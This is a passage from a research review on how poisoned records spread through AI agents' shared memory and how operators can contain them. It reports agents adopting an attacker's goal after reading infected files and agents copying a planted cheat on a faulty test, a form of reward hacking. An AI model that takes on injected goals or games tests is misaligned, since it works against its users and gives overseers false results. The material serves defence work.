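When poison is rare, a poisoned record produces an average of c/r copies before it is removed. This ratio corresponds to what epidemiologists call a disease's reproduction number. An outbreak grows if that number is above 1.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how infection spread among assistants with separate private memories whose users exchanged files. In simulations with 30 assistants, each one infected early went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. In groups of 3 to 12, a single poisoned file reached an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

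The main limit on the spread was how often assistants read infected files. Only 18% to 55% of an uninfected assistant's file reads involved one, but 69% to 100% of those exposures led it to adopt the attacker's goal. A shared memory might remove much of this limit, because users wouldn't have to exchange files. However, the researchers tuned the attack to each model, and the main version required assistants to send files to an outside service, so an operator could stop it by blocking those connections.

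Sharing can also be accidental. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that separate attempts at the same coding benchmark task had different result files but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite what another had left.

Agents may also copy bad behaviour that no attacker designed to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told them not to cheat by writing code specially to pass it. In 12 networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the previous work of six neighbours.

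On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, an increase of about 40% per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. One planted cheater is 0.4% of a network, so the initial share of cheaters very poorly predicted the eventual damage.

Neighbouring agents might cheat for a shared reason, so the difference between 44% and 2% doesn't prove copying. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence of copying. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A memory system should therefore probably delete rejected records instead of labelling them.

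Timing also affects how well warnings work. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Other results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A fresh agent cheated 39% of the time when it received only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time when the notes came from an agent that had seen an empty record. The copying rate can therefore be close to zero for some models and tasks. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in shared memory has lasting effects.

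### Cleaning before summarising

Malicious content may be easiest to stop before the system summarises it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether one agent was hostile. Another model kept a running summary for the other agents. Every summary passed a standard toxicity check, but later replies averaged a toxicity score of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one.

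Cleaning the finished summaries reduced this gap from 0.140 to only between 0.086 and 0.103. Removing or rewriting hostile messages before summarising them reduced it to about 0.0005. Hostile language is easier to recognise than a plausible false fix, so the same filter wouldn't necessarily protect a skill. But the result suggests an operator should check the original logs as well as the skill file.

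### Expiry

Poisoned entries can stay in memory indefinitely unless something deletes them. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an instruction that entered Letta's memory in the first session was still at the top of the memory given to the agent before the twentieth session.

Deleting every record after a fixed time may not help, because it removes honest records too. Suppose each session reads five random records and writes one, and each poisoned record it reads has a 30% chance of poisoning the new one. While poisoned records are rare, new records are 1.5 times as likely to be poisoned as existing ones. Contamination therefore grows however long records last, and shorter lifetimes make it grow faster. If that chance were 10%, contamination would shrink, and shorter lifetimes would make it shrink faster.

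Expiry changes the outcome only if it removes poisoned records faster than honest ones. Xiong and colleagues tested two rules that could do this, one of which deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a given period. With reliable checks on what entered memory, this rule removed 60% to 83% of records across three agents and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, it would not remove poisoned records that the agent retrieves often.

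The other rule deletes a record if tasks that used it have turned out badly on average. With an accurate evaluator, this raised the accuracy of the hospital agent from 38.9% to 42.7% and of an agent that identifies network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the evaluator, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the evaluator sometimes deleted good records. These experiments involved ordinary errors, not attackers, whose records might do harm even when the agent completes its task.

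A third approach penalises records of doubtful origin when deciding what to keep. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), this cut the success rate of injected records from 79% to zero, and that of attacks that spread between agents from over 60% to 3%. The tests used small models, and the approach works only if the system can tell which origins are doubtful.

### Deletion by source and rollback

Deleting only the attackers' own records often comes too late. In the illustration with c = 10% and r = 4%, the pool starts with 1,000 poisoned records. After 20 rounds it has about 3,100, of which only about 440 are originals. Deleting those leaves 86% of the poisoned records, and contamination returns to its previous level about three rounds later.

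For this reason, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it also removes everything the model derived from the deleted message. Its system, DeLLM, keeps a graph of which messages each later message depended on. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills and other derived memories, withdrawing and repairing them when their source changes. Lin and colleagues note that a single memory can leave traces in logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons and other shared stores. The graph therefore has to cover all of them.

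A system can use the same graph to limit trust in derived records before anyone confirms an attack. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can earn trust by sounding confident if the system judges records only by their content. Its method sets a record's trust to the lower of its content and source scores, and applies that limit to records derived from it. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing good ones, which may do less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

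Deleting everything derived from a malicious log can also remove useful knowledge. If a skill draws on 30 logs and two are malicious, deleting the skill discards what the agent learned from the other 28. The operator can rebuild the skill from those 28 logs if the system has kept them. Ding and colleagues point out that summarising often destroys the information needed to trace knowledge to its source, while a log that nobody can alter makes auditing easy but deletion impossible.

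Rollback restores a version saved before the attack, so the operator does not have to trace individual records. It works for skills and model weights as well as stored records, and for weights it is more reliable than waiting for clean training to gradually remove a backdoor. But if the operator discovers the attack after 20 nights, rollback also discards 20 nights of lessons from honest contributors, unless the system can replay the clean logs. The operator also has to know when the attack began, or the restored version may already be poisoned.

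Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.
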